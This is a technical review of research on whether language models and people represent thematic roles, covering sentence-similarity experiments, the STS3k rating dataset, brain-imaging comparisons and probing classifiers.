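Denning and colleagues presented an earlier version of the study at the 2024 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. That version gives the same figures for BERT, GPT-2 and people in Experiment 1. Llama 2 and Persimmon appear only in a footnote, which reports the same general pattern for them.

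The figures for Experiment 2 changed more. In the 2024 version, BERT had a small but significant preference for same-role pairs that differed in one feature (z = 2.42). In the 2025 version, z is 1.94, which isn't significant after correction for the number of tests. GPT-2's results kept their direction but became weaker. For one, two and three differing features, its z values fell from 10.21, 8.17 and 10.29 to 5.06, 2.78 and 4.46. Whether BERT appears sensitive to roles at all therefore depends on the version, while GPT-2's odd pattern appears in both.

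The share of people who rated the same-role pair higher rose from 56.9% in the 2024 version to 70.3% in the later one. In the 2024 version, 120 people rated only the 12 sets, and 31.4% of them rated the opposite-role pair higher, while 11.7% rated both pairs the same. The increase came with the second group, whose pairs were properly matched, so the later figure is the better estimate.

### Newer models

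No one appears to have repeated either experiment on newer models with public weights. The closest evidence is in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which also studied the hidden state of the full stop. It used seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the full stop's hidden state alone. With simple active sentences such as "the spy helped the poet", it reconstructed every sentence correctly, at all five layers they tried. Any of 80 occupations could be the subject or the object, so the hidden state must distinguish "the captain helped the baker" from "the baker helped the captain". (Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, could read off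 the subject and object of such sentences with simple linear classifiers.)

McCoy and colleagues then asked how the full stop stores the sentence. They tried to rebuild its hidden state as a sum of terms, one for each word paired with its place in the sentence. For a mixture of structures that included passives, this worked much better when they defined a word's place by counting from both ends of the sentence than when they used its grammatical position. They conclude that the full stop mainly captures the linear order of the words, not their syntactic structure.

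This gives a reason to expect the result of Experiment 1 in newer models too. In "the lawyer saved the author", the verb is third from the left and third from the right. The verb and both instances of "the" keep their positions in the role swap, so three of the five words match. In the passive, no word keeps both its position from the left and its position from the right. If similarity followed such matches, the role swap would be closer than the passive to the base sentence. The calculation is crude, because neighbouring positions may have similar vectors, and McCoy and colleagues did not compare the cosines of such pairs.

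Other work finds a larger role for grammatical form. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared sentences with partners that had the same syntax. The similarity between partners stayed above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the hidden states of all the tokens into one long vector, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. Removing the component shared by sentences with that syntax lowered the similarity considerably. Removing the component for a different, randomly chosen syntax had less effect, at every layer for the averages and at the first and last layers for the long vectors. However, partners with the same sequence of parts of speech also have the same length and the same kinds of word in the same places, so the result doesn't separate the effect of grammar from that of position.

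A replication wouldn't need new sentences to separate them, because the materials for Experiment 2 already contain a suitable comparison:

| Sentence | Giver | First person mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| It was the woman who the man gave the milk to | man | woman |
| It was the man who gave the milk to the woman | man | man |
| It was the woman who gave the milk to the man | woman | woman |

All three sentences have the same words and the same length. If a model placed the first sentence closer to the second than to the third, word overlap, length and the order of the two people could not explain the result. Denning and colleagues have made their data and code public, so anyone could run this test on the original four models or on newer ones.

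## Graded ratings of rearranged sentences, and a comparison with brain responses

Denning and colleagues asked which of a few kinds of sentence pairs people and models treat as most similar. Their design doesn't show how similarity falls as more of a sentence is rearranged, or whether a model's similarities fall along with people's. Fodor and colleagues' dataset, STS3k, has enough pairs and raters to examine both questions.

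The dataset contains 2,800 pairs of handwritten sentences. Each sentence is a single clause with a subject, a verb and an object, sometimes with extras such as adjectives, an indirect object, a time or a place. The researchers left out pronouns, names, conjunctions and, except in passives, auxiliary verbs. They recruited 523 people online and kept the 501 who failed no more than one of the ten attention checks. Each person rated 110 pairs from 1 to 7, which gave about 20 ratings per pair, and the researchers rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. Corrected split-half reliability was 0.953 overall and 0.940 for the hardest pairs, so disagreement among raters can't explain a model's low score.

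The instructions asked people to consider both the meanings of the individual words and the overall idea. A middling rating for a role-swapped pair may therefore mean that people followed the instructions and counted the shared words as similarity, even though the event had changed. People also had to give a very low rating if either sentence made no sense at all. Rearranging words easily produces odd sentences, so some low ratings may reflect oddness more than a difference in meaning.

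### Ordinary and adversarial pairs

In 1,065 of the pairs, sentences with fewer words in common also tend to be less alike in meaning, as in older benchmarks. One such pair is "Malaria infects millions of people each year" and "Malaria occurs mostly in tropical countries". Fodor and colleagues call the other 1,735 pairs adversarial because they designed these pairs so that a model would fail if it represented only which words a sentence contains.

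| Kind of adversarial pair | Number | Difference between the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Added modifiers | 679 | One sentence has one to six extra details |
| Double swap | 538 | Two of the subject, verb and object change places |
| Triple swap | 197 | The subject, verb and object all change places |
| Quadruple swap | 179 | The indirect object changes places too |
| Paraphrase | 71 | Similar meaning, few or no shared words |
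| Implicit negation | 71 | Opposite situations, without "not" |

Some swaps change much more than who did what to whom, as in the earlier pair about the firm and the new government. The adversarial portion therefore tests sensitivity to rearrangement in general, including changes in roles.

The next table gives the Spearman correlation between human ratings and the similarities from five models.

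| Model | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | 0.800 | −0.291 | 0.368 |
| SentBERT | 0.866 | 0.145 | 0.580 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 | 0.598 |
| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 | 0.701 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.672 |

SentBERT is a sentence transformer built on MPNet, like the one Nikolaev and Padó examined. DefSent is a version of RoBERTa further trained on about 100,000 words and their dictionary definitions. VerbNet-CN is the researchers' own model, which compares sentences role by role.

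On the ordinary pairs, the transformers do very well and the word average is close behind. On the adversarial pairs, the transformers' scores collapse, except for DefSent's, which falls by about half. VerbNet-CN scores about the same on both kinds of pairs, although DefSent scores higher over the whole dataset. The researchers suspect that DefSent benefits from its training on definitions, but they don't know why this would help.

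### How the mix of pairs shapes a correlation

The word average's correlation on the adversarial pairs is negative, which is worse than the roughly zero that random guessing would average. The word average ignores word order, but that alone would only make it uninformative about the swaps. The correlation is negative because it is computed across different kinds of pair, as these illustrative figures show.

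| Kind of pair | Word overlap | Overlap rank | Human rating | Rating rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added modifiers | 0.60 | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Double swap | 1.00 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Quadruple swap | 0.95 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. If we drop the added modifiers, overlap ranks the remaining two kinds in the same order as people do, and the correlation becomes 1. The sign and size of the score therefore depend on both the model and how many pairs of each kind the dataset contains.

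A high score can be just as misleading. For example, an absurd rule that counts two sentences as similar if their lengths differ, and dissimilar otherwise, gives a correlation of 0.87 here. Only the pair with added modifiers differs in length, so the rule ranks that pair as the most similar and ties the other two.

A transformer's similarities can match human ratings less well on the adversarial pairs for two reasons. They may fall too little when words change places, or too much when a sentence gains a few details. The second error has nothing to do with roles, but the overall correlation doesn't separate it from the first.

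Fodor and colleagues also compared the average similarity of each kind of pair. They first divided each model's averages by its average for pairs with added modifiers, and did the same for the human ratings. On that scale, human ratings fell steadily, from about 0.6 for pairs with one changed element to about 0.4 for quadruple swaps. The similarities from SentBERT and the OpenAI embeddings changed much less. Across eight kinds of pair, the average gap between model and human values was 0.37 for the word average, 0.30 for OpenAI, 0.29 for SentBERT, 0.23 for DefSent and 0.18 for VerbNet-CN.

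This is better evidence that the transformers give rearrangement too little weight, though dividing by the value for added modifiers brings back some of the same problem. If a model's similarity drops too much when details are added, the divisor is too small and the scaled similarity of every other kind of pair is too high. The OpenAI embeddings were also somewhat sensitive to rearrangement, since they gave quadruple swaps lower similarity than double swaps.

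### What a passive costs

Adding or changing one modifier, such as an adjective or a place, lowered the average similarity rating by 0.216, or about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale. Putting one sentence in the passive lowered it by only 0.097, or about 0.6 points.

Fodor and colleagues find the passive result especially interesting because an active sentence and its passive are true in the same circumstances. They take the drop in ratings to mean that people count emphasis and connotation as part of meaning. But some raters may simply have misread a passive, and others may have marked it down for its wording. People also seem reluctant to use the top of the scale, since no pair averaged above 0.975 even though some of the attention checks paired a sentence with itself.

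Whatever the reason, changing a sentence to the passive lowers its similarity rating only slightly. Turning "the tiger punched the panther" into a passive should lower its rating less than changing "the tiger" to "the old tiger". This fits Denning and colleagues' finding that people rated a passive about as close to the original as an active sentence with near-synonyms.

### Comparing sentences role by role

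VerbNet-CN takes its name from VerbNet, a database of verbs and the roles that go with them, and ConceptNet, the source of its word vectors. It doesn't represent a sentence as one vector. It keeps a separate vector for each role and compares two sentences as follows:

1. A program called SemParse labels the parts of each sentence with their roles.
2. The researchers correct the labels by hand where the program missed the main verb or treated similar parts inconsistently.
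3. They merge the labels into eight categories: verb, agent, patient, theme (roughly, a thing that moves or is somewhere), time, manner, location and trajectory.
4. For each category, the model averages the fixed vectors of the words in it, leaving out words such as "the".
5. It computes the cosine between the two agents, the two patients, and so on. If a role has no counterpart, fixed rules may pair it with a different one, such as an agent with a patient.
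6. It takes a weighted average of these cosines, with a weight of 3 for the verb, 2 each for agent, patient and theme, and 0.5 for each of the rest.

Suppose the vectors for "tiger" and "panther" have a cosine of 0.5. The second sentences below then compare with "the tiger punched the panther" like this:

| Part of the sentence | Weight | The panther was punched by the tiger | The panther punched the tiger |
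|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patient | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 5/7, or 0.71 |

The passive gets a perfect score because the labels depend on the event rather than the grammar. Swapping the roles lowers the score more when the participants are less alike. If the cosine between them is 0.1, as it might be for a tiger and a plumber, the score falls to 0.49.

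VerbNet-CN receives the correct roles, such as who punched whom, in its first two steps, while the transformers receive only the sentences. VerbNet-CN's success therefore shows that similarities based on correct roles look a good deal like human ratings, not that it understands sentences better than a transformer does.

The hand corrections make little difference. When Fodor and colleagues had GPT-4 label the roles instead, the correlations were 0.685 on the ordinary pairs and 0.627 on the adversarial ones. They also built a related model, AMR-CN, which takes its structure from Abstract Meaning Representation, a way of representing a sentence's meaning as a graph. AMR-CN uses an automatic parser and weights every role equally, and its correlations were 0.631 and 0.608.

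The weights can't be the main reason for the result, because AMR-CN has no such weights and does nearly as well. The researchers estimated the larger weights from a separate set of ratings of simple sentences, but they chose the 0.5 by intuition, expecting details such as time and place to matter less. That choice could have affected the result, because a low weight for details keeps similarity high for pairs with added modifiers, which make up 39% of the adversarial portion.

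Graphs without word vectors did badly. Smatch, a standard measure that counts the connections two graphs share, had a correlation of only 0.029 on the adversarial pairs. Presumably this is because such graphs show only that two sentences have different agents, while raters also care whether those agents are a tiger and a panther or a tiger and a plumber.

On the ordinary pairs, VerbNet-CN does worse than averaging all the words, and it handles paraphrases and implicit negation poorly. It was also built for single-clause sentences. Fodor and colleagues offer it as a demonstration that explicit roles help and don't expect it to replace transformers.

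### Training models on the ratings

A low correlation might only mean that cosine similarity weights a model's information badly. To test whether training could correct this, Fodor and colleagues trained small networks, with 8 to 11,810 parameters, to predict the human ratings from the sentence embeddings. They first reduced the embeddings to eight numbers to match VerbNet-CN's eight roles.

When they split the whole dataset randomly into training and test pairs, VerbNet-CN's correlation stayed around 0.7 at every network size. The transformers' correlations were 0.2 to 0.3 with the smallest network and rose to a similar level as the networks grew, with the best results between 0.7 and 0.8. When they trained on the ordinary pairs and tested on the adversarial ones, excluding implicit negation, VerbNet-CN stayed near 0.6 and none of the transformers learned the task. Results were similar with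 the full embeddings.

The comparison at the smallest size unfairly favors VerbNet-CN over the transformers. A network with no hidden layer can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. That is enough for VerbNet-CN, because its eight numbers are already similarities between the two sentences. The transformers' numbers represent the sentences themselves, and no weighted sum of them can determine whether two sentences match.

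A further test avoided this problem by adjusting all of SentBERT's weights. When the pairs were divided at random, SentBERT and VerbNet-CN both reached about 0.80 to 0.85. After training on ordinary pairs only, SentBERT reached about 0.4 on the adversarial pairs, compared with 0.57 for VerbNet-CN.

SentBERT can therefore learn to treat rearranged sentences roughly as people do, given examples. But it may have partly learned a shortcut. The pairs were divided at random, so the training set contains every kind of pair, and a model could learn that sentences with the same words in a new order are usually rated about 0.4, without working out what changed. Because the test set also mixes the kinds, this shortcut would raise the correlation considerably.

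Fodor and colleagues conclude from the other division that transformers, unlike people, don't readily generalise to new kinds of sentence pair. That description is fair, but training on this set does little to make a model generalise better. Ordinary pairs with fewer words in common tend to get lower ratings, so a model can do well on them by relying on shared words. People already care who did what when they come to the task, and VerbNet-CN has these roles built in.

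### The same models on a second set of ratings

For their brain study, *When word order matters*, Fodor and colleagues wrote 108 new sentences in six sets of 18. Each set starts from a base sentence, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some versions add an adjective or several details, and some replace the subject, verb or object. Others rearrange the nouns, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these, both sentences come from the same set and so share much of their vocabulary.

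The researchers recruited 502 people to rate the pairs and kept 486 of them. The instructions and rating scale were the same as for STS3k. The pairs with shared vocabulary received about 22 ratings each, with a reliability of 0.954. The other pairs received about six each. The figures below are partial Spearman correlations with the ratings, controlling for differences in sentence length. The transformer figures are averages of the separate correlations for five models: ERNIE, AMRBART, SentBERT, DefSent and the OpenAI embeddings.

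| Model | All 5,778 pairs | The 918 pairs with shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | 0.510 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | 0.568 | 0.639 |
| VerbNet-CN | lower than the transformers | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate the pairs | 0.616 | 0.838 |

GPT-4 rated one pair at a time on a scale from 0 to 1, with much the same instructions as the human raters. Its ratings came closest to theirs on both sets of pairs. VerbNet-CN also depended on GPT-4 here to label the roles.

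On the 918 pairs, VerbNet-CN is only 0.06 ahead of the transformers. The gap was far larger on the adversarial pairs in STS3k, where the same five transformers average 0.22 and VerbNet-CN scores 0.647. The sentences have changed much more than the models, and the best sign of this is the word average, which rose from −0.291 to 0.437. In the new set, sentences with more words in common also tend to be more alike in meaning.

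The way the researchers built the sets explains why. A sentence and a copy with one added adjective have nearly the same words and nearly the same meaning. At the other extreme, the rearranged sentences also come with replaced words and added details, so many pairs differ in both wording and roles. STS3k's adversarial portion has far fewer pairs in which wording and meaning change together. Adding one such pair to the earlier illustration is enough to reverse the result:

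| Kind of pair | Word overlap | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Added modifiers | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Double swap | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Quadruple swap | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Rearranged, with new words and details | 0.40 | 0.2 |

The new pair ranks last on both measures, and the correlation rises from −0.5 to 0.4. Controlling for length may also help. Added details make one sentence longer and reduce its overlap with the other, so removing the effect of length removes part of the penalty for such pairs in word-based measures.

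The transformers' better score therefore doesn't show that they represent roles better in this dataset. When Fodor and colleagues plotted the similarities against the human ratings, the OpenAI embeddings still overestimated the similarity of rearranged pairs, while VerbNet-CN underestimated it.

### Comparing models with brain activity

For comparison, Fodor and colleagues scanned the brains of 39 people as they read the same 108 sentences without rating them. They analysed data from 30 people, excluding seven who answered too few comprehension questions correctly and two who moved too much. Most of the 30 read each sentence four times, one sentence at a time, for two to seven seconds. The scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in cubes of tissue 1.6 millimetres wide called voxels.

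A voxel has no counterpart in a language model, so brain activity and model representations can't be compared directly. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how similar the sentences are to one another in the brain and in the model. For each person, the researchers computed the cosine between the patterns of voxel activity for every pair of sentences, which gave a 108-by-108 table. They made a table of the same size from each model's similarities and correlated it with the brain table, again controlling for differences in length. A high correlation means that sentences that evoke similar patterns in the brain also tend to have similar representations in the model.

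They used only voxels that responded fairly consistently when a sentence was repeated. The results below are averages over the 30 people and are for the language network, a group of brain regions that respond mainly to language.

| Model | Correlation with brain activity, 918 pairs | Correlation with ratings, 918 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
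| AMR graphs, compared with Smatch | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Human ratings | near 0 | — |

The researchers had predicted the order of the word average, the transformers and VerbNet-CN in writing before the study. Both differences are statistically clear (p < 0.0001). Of the transformers they tested, only DefSent, which also did best on STS3k's adversarial pairs, did not have a negative correlation. Over all 5,778 pairs, every model in the main comparison had a positive correlation, and the transformers did no better than the word average. In most of those pairs, the two sentences are about different things, so the words alone are enough to tell them apart.

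Fodor and colleagues take the results for the 918 pairs as evidence that the brain represents sentence structure in a way that transformers' sentence representations do not. The evidence that VerbNet-CN matches the brain better than the transformers do is fairly convincing, but its match is still weak. Its correlation of 0.070 corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in ranks. Noise must explain some of this weakness, because brain scans of individual people are much noisier than averaged ratings.

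The human ratings are harder to explain. If brain activity in the language network reflects what sentences mean to people, people's judgments of meaning should predict it at least as well as VerbNet-CN does, but they barely predict it at all. Noise would push a correlation towards zero, but it wouldn't explain why the word average matches the ratings and not the brain responses.

The researchers call this result surprising and point to differences between the tasks. The raters compared sentences side by side, with instructions to consider the words, and saw many pairs with very similar structures. In the scanner, a different group read single sentences for their meaning. These differences could well matter because context easily changes similarity judgments. They also mean that ratings and brain activity measure different things, so a model that matches one better may not match the other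 better.

Participants who answered more of the questions correctly tended to show the expected pattern of correlations more strongly, which is some evidence that the brain data reflect comprehension. However, the main figures use a three-second window in the middle of each presentation. The researchers had planned to use the last three seconds, but changed the window after participants reported having more time than they needed. The planned window gives similar but weaker results.

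### Length, appearance and layers

Participants read the sentences in the scanner, so two sentences might evoke similar activity because they looked alike. The researchers excluded the early visual areas from their main analysis, but patterns related to appearance can turn up elsewhere in the brain. For instance, any two long sentences evoked similar activity in many regions, whatever they were about, while short sentences showed no such effect. This may be because longer sentences take more effort to process, or because they contain the same set of roles. The main results changed little when the researchers controlled for this effect.

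One reviewer, whose report eLife published with the paper, remained concerned that the AMR graphs matched activity in the visual cortex better than activity anywhere else, even though a graph of meaning contains nothing about how a sentence looks. Fodor and colleagues responded with a stricter test that controlled for how similar the visual cortex's responses to the sentences were. The order of the four models stayed the same. The transformers' correlations fell sharply, to below those of VerbNet-CN and the AMR graphs even over all 5,778 pairs, while VerbNet-CN's fell much less.

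After the revision, the reviewer still noted that, outside the visual cortex, this control reduces the match with the models of sentence structure. Appearance therefore probably contributes to the correlations, though it doesn't seem to explain VerbNet-CN's lead over the transformers.

Fodor and colleagues compared each layer of Llama 3 with brain responses, and the results show how much appearance can matter. On the 918 pairs, the first two layers had strongly negative correlations, like the word average. The next two had slightly positive correlations, close to VerbNet-CN's, and those from layer 4 onwards were moderately negative. Over all the pairs, layer 2 matched brain responses best of any model.

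Before the control for visual similarity, Llama 3's layer 2 matched the brain responses best over all pairs, probably mostly because of the sentences' length and appearance. The early layers' similarities looked much like those based on sentence length and on activity in the visual cortex. After the control, the best layer over all pairs was around layer 28, and every layer fell well below VerbNet-CN. The early match is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3 represents sentences in a more brain-like way in its early layers than in its later ones.

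### Other objections to the measurements

The models also differ in how their representations are compared. The transformers and the word average use cosine similarity, the AMR graphs use Smatch, which counts shared connections, and VerbNet-CN uses a weighted average over roles. A reviewer pointed out that the choice of measure can determine the result. The same AMR graphs correlate positively with brain activity under Smatch but negatively under WWLK, which turns each part of the graph into a vector before comparing. Fodor and colleagues agreed that each correlation depends on both the model and its measure, and argued that this is mostly unavoidable when the representations are so different.

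The brain comparison weakens any general claim that explicit structure makes a model brain-like. AMR-CN did almost as well as VerbNet-CN on STS3k, but its correlation with brain activity was low. The researchers suggest that it extracts roles too crudely, which may be true, but they did not raise this problem when discussing its STS3k results. At a reviewer's request, they added two models based purely on grammatical structure, which also did badly. Such models are sensitive to the form of a sentence but largely ignore which words fill each position.

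Another reviewer objected that the sentences in a set differ in their words as well as in their structure, and suggested pairs that differ in one respect only, such as "the boy kicked the ball" and "the ball kicked the boy". Fodor and colleagues replied that they wanted richer sentences and a range of similarities, which such pairs can't provide. (A low correlation also doesn't show that a model lacks the information, as the same reviewer argued and the researchers accept.)

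The most useful request was for a separate analysis of each kind of pair, especially the rearranged ones. Fodor and colleagues declined because they consider the comparison between kinds to be the informative part and because each analysis would have far fewer pairs. The loss of statistical power matters, particularly with noisy brain data, but it should hardly be a problem for the ratings, which are much less noisy. Separate analyses would remove the effect of mixing kinds and show whether VerbNet-CN gives lower similarity scores to the rearrangements people find more drastic, or only scores rearranged pairs lower than the rest.

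No reanalysis of these data can settle whether the brain responses reflect the participants' roles or only their order. All 108 sentences are active, so the agent nearly always comes before the verb and the other participants after it. A model that matched nouns by their position in each sentence would therefore behave much like VerbNet-CN, without representing agents at all. Adding passive sentences would separate these explanations. If "the equipment was brought to the director by the cameraman" evoked nearly the same activity as the base sentence, despite its different word order, that would be evidence for roles.

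## Role information that is present but has little effect on similarity

A model's internal activity may contain information about who did what to whom even if that information barely affects its similarities. A model *encodes* thematic roles if its internal activity differs systematically depending on who the agent is, so that a suitable method could recover the agent. The roles are *prominent* if they account for enough of the difference between representations to affect the cosine noticeably. The model *uses* the roles if changing the activity that encodes them changes its output. Cosine similarity measures only prominence, so the comparison of active, passive and role-swapped sentences by Denning and colleagues does not establish whether a model encodes or uses the roles.

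### A sentence in three numbers

Suppose a model represents each sentence by three numbers, one for its content words, one for its roles and one for its grammatical form.

| Sentence | Content | Role | Form | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The panther punched the tiger | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.984 |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | 1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.603 |

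Each vector has a squared length of 1 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 1.26. The dot product with the first sentence is 1.24 for the role swap and 0.76 for the passive, which gives the cosines in the table. The role swap is much closer to the first sentence than the passive is, as it was in all four models. The role number still identifies the agent perfectly, since it is positive when the tiger throws the punch and negative when the panther does.

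If r is the size of the role number and g the size of the form number, the cosine is (1 − r² + g²)/(1 + r² + g²) for the role swap and (1 + r² − g²)/(1 + r² + g²) for the passive. The passive is therefore closer only when r is greater than g. Tversky's formula gave the same condition for human ratings, with r and g as saliences. Even if a person knows who threw the punch and a model's representation encodes it, the person's ratings and the model's cosines could differ on which sentence is closer, because r is greater than g for one and smaller for the other.

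The size of the role number doesn't show whether the model uses it. The number contributes less than 1% of the vector's squared length, but a later layer could multiply it by 50, and it would then determine whether the model predicts "panther" or "tiger" after "The one who got hurt was the". Alternatively, no later layer may use the number, even though a researcher could recover the agent from the vector.

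If these were three actual units, standardising them would remove the pattern by giving all three the same scale. In a real model, each kind of information is probably spread over many units. Standardising each unit doesn't strengthen a weak pattern that contributes only a little to each of hundreds of units.

### Classifiers trained on pairs of sentences

Denning and colleagues looked for encoded roles using a linear support vector machine, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. They used the giving sentences from Experiment 2, such as "the man gave the woman the milk". They subtracted one representation from the other for each pair, then trained the classifier to predict from these differences whether the two sentences in a pair had the same roles or opposite ones.

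They trained each classifier on 10 of the 12 grammatical structures and tested it on sentence pairs that combined the other two. Each layer had 66 tests, one for each choice of two held-out structures, and each test used 9,000 training pairs and 200 test pairs. Holding out structures guards against shortcuts. If the training pairs used only simple actives and passives, for example, a classifier could learn that two sentences have the same roles if their nouns come in opposite orders and only one of them contains "by".

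Many layers scored significantly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but mostly below 0.6. Layer 5 of GPT-2 did best, with a confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667 for its average accuracy. Its accuracy on individual tests ranged from 0.32 to 0.995, and was at or below chance on nearly 35% of them. Denning and colleagues take this as limited evidence that the hidden units represent roles, and doubt that even the best layer does so reliably across structures.

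The accuracy of 0.32 came from testing a simple passive against an active cleft with "to". This is far enough below chance to suggest that the classifier had learned a cue that led to wrong answers for these structures. One possible cue is noun order, which also complicates the similarity results for these sentences.

### What a linear classifier can find in a difference

These low accuracies may also result from the classifier's design. In the three-number example, subtracting the passive from the first sentence leaves a role number of 0. Subtracting the role swap from the first sentence leaves 0.2, or −0.2 if the order is reversed. Same-role pairs therefore lie between two groups of opposite-role pairs, and a single threshold at 0.1 puts the opposite-role pairs at −0.2 on the same side as the same-role pairs.

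This limit applies to any representation, however clearly it encodes the roles. Let A and B be the two held-out structures, with the subscript 1 when the man gives and 2 when the woman gives. Each set of sentences then provides four test pairs, and their differences satisfy

(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) = (A₁ − B₂) + (A₂ − B₁)

The pairs on the left have the same roles and those on the right have opposite roles. The classifier computes a weighted sum, so its scores for the left-hand pairs have the same total as its scores for the right-hand pairs. It therefore can't place both left-hand pairs above the threshold and both right-hand pairs below it, and gets at most three of the four right, an accuracy of 0.75. Denning and colleagues also tried joining the two vectors end to end instead of subtracting them, which has the same maximum accuracy.

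The argument assumes that the researchers always subtract structure B from structure A. If they instead always subtract the sentence in which the woman gives from the one in which the man gives, every opposite-role pair falls on the same side and one threshold is enough. Their description of the classifier doesn't specify the order. But accuracy in one test was 0.995, well above the ceiling, so the order must have depended on the roles in at least some pairs.

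The classifier could therefore have succeeded, and its low scores are evidence against a simple, strong encoding of roles at the tokens Denning and colleagues examined. This evidence is weaker than it would be if the classifier had only had to identify the giver in a single sentence. They also acknowledge that the role information could be at other tokens, or in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

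### An attention head that picks out the giver

The same kind of classifier did much better with BERT's attention heads. For each sentence and each head, Denning and colleagues took the ten attention weights linking the two people to each other, to the verb and to the object. They joined the weights of two sentences end to end and again trained the classifier to predict whether the roles matched.

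Of BERT's 144 heads, head 5 in layer 11 did best, with an average accuracy of 0.79. Unlike the best GPT-2 layer, it was about equally accurate however much the sentences differed in grammar, from 0.801 when no features differed to 0.784 when three did. (An average of 0.79 also exceeds the ceiling of 0.75, so here too the order of the sentences within a pair must have carried some information.)

The head's attention weights may explain why it works. In "the woman was given the milk by the man", the man is the agent, although he comes last, and the woman is the patient. In sentences like this, the verb and "milk" attended more to the agent than to the patient, and the patient attended more to the agent than the agent did to the patient. This held in most of the sentence structures, whatever the agent's grammatical position.

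Only BERT could be tested this way. In the other three models, a token can't attend to later tokens, so some of the ten weights would be missing, and which ones would depend on the structure. These models may well have role-sensitive heads, but finding them requires another method.

The attention heads and hidden states differ partly in where in the sentence they were measured. The hidden-state classifiers used only the classification token or the full stop, whereas the attention weights link the people, the verb and the object directly. BERT might identify the agent at those words but pass little of that information to the classification token.

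Denning and colleagues point out that the head's 0.79 is higher than the proportion of people who rated the same-role pair as more similar (70.3%). This doesn't mean that BERT identifies roles better than people do, because the classifier had thousands of labelled examples, while the participants answered a question about similarity that didn't mention roles.

### Finding the agent in a single sentence

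Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity, on one sentence at a time. In an early study that separated grammar from plausibility, *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to tell subjects from objects in BERT and GPT-2, and tested them on sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef". In early layers, the hidden states depended mostly on the word itself, so "onion" was represented like an object wherever it appeared. In later layers, word order was crucial for nouns in such unlikely positions. Grammatical subjects aren't always agents, but a model needs to distinguish subjects from objects to work out the roles.

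Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for roles in four small models that they had trained only to predict words. They used a simple read-out to find the words in a sentence that answered a question such as "Who took a walk?", and scored the overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. With the trained layers frozen, the scores were between 36 and 45, compared with 24 to 26 for layers with random weights. Training all the weights on the task raised the scores to between 45 and 66. Models therefore learn something about roles from predicting words, though in ordinary text a reader can often guess the answer by choosing what is plausible.

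*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) reported far clearer results from much larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The test sentences involved a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger, in constructions that included actives, passives and clefts. Each person was the agent equally often in first and second place. A linear probe identified a person's role from the hidden state of the last token with accuracies of 0.989, 0.975 and 0.978 in the three models, respectively.

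All three models therefore encode roles at the end of the sentence, in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Dawlah and colleagues didn't compare the cosines of role-swapped pairs, so it is still unknown how prominent the roles are in those representations. The models are also larger and newer than those Denning and colleagues tested, and the task is simpler, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes to the improvement.

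The probes generalised badly to people they weren't trained on. A probe trained on two of the noun pairs and tested on the remaining one reached 0.283, well below chance. For Qwen, a probe on the person's own token reached 0.594. The model may encode combinations such as "doctor as agent" instead of marking agents the same way in every sentence, but this would explain an accuracy near 0.5, not 0.283. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance result to their probe setup, because it appeared in every part of the hidden state they examined.

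The difference between familiar and new nouns also matters for similarity. If the representations of "doctor as agent" and "driver as agent" have little in common, the model has no single role number like the one in the example, and swapping the roles moves the representation in a different direction for each pair of people.

### Why a learned feature can have little weight

There is evidence from simpler networks that information can have little weight in a network's representations even when the network has fully learned it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Even after the networks had learned all the features, some were far more prominent in the representations than others. A feature's prominence depended on its complexity, how common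 it was in the data, when the network learned it, and its position in the output.

A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), attributes part of this to the order in which networks learn features. Networks tend to learn simpler features first, and the features they learn first tend to dominate. Training a network on the harder feature first narrowed the gap between it and the simpler one.

Thematic roles are more complex than grammatical form in this sense. We can score noun order as +1 if the tiger comes first and −1 if second, and voice as +1 for active sentences and −1 for passive ones.

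| Sentence | Order | Voice | Order × voice | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | +1 | +1 | +1 | tiger |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | −1 | −1 | +1 | tiger |
| The panther punched the tiger | −1 | +1 | −1 | panther |
| The tiger was punched by the panther | +1 | −1 | −1 | panther |

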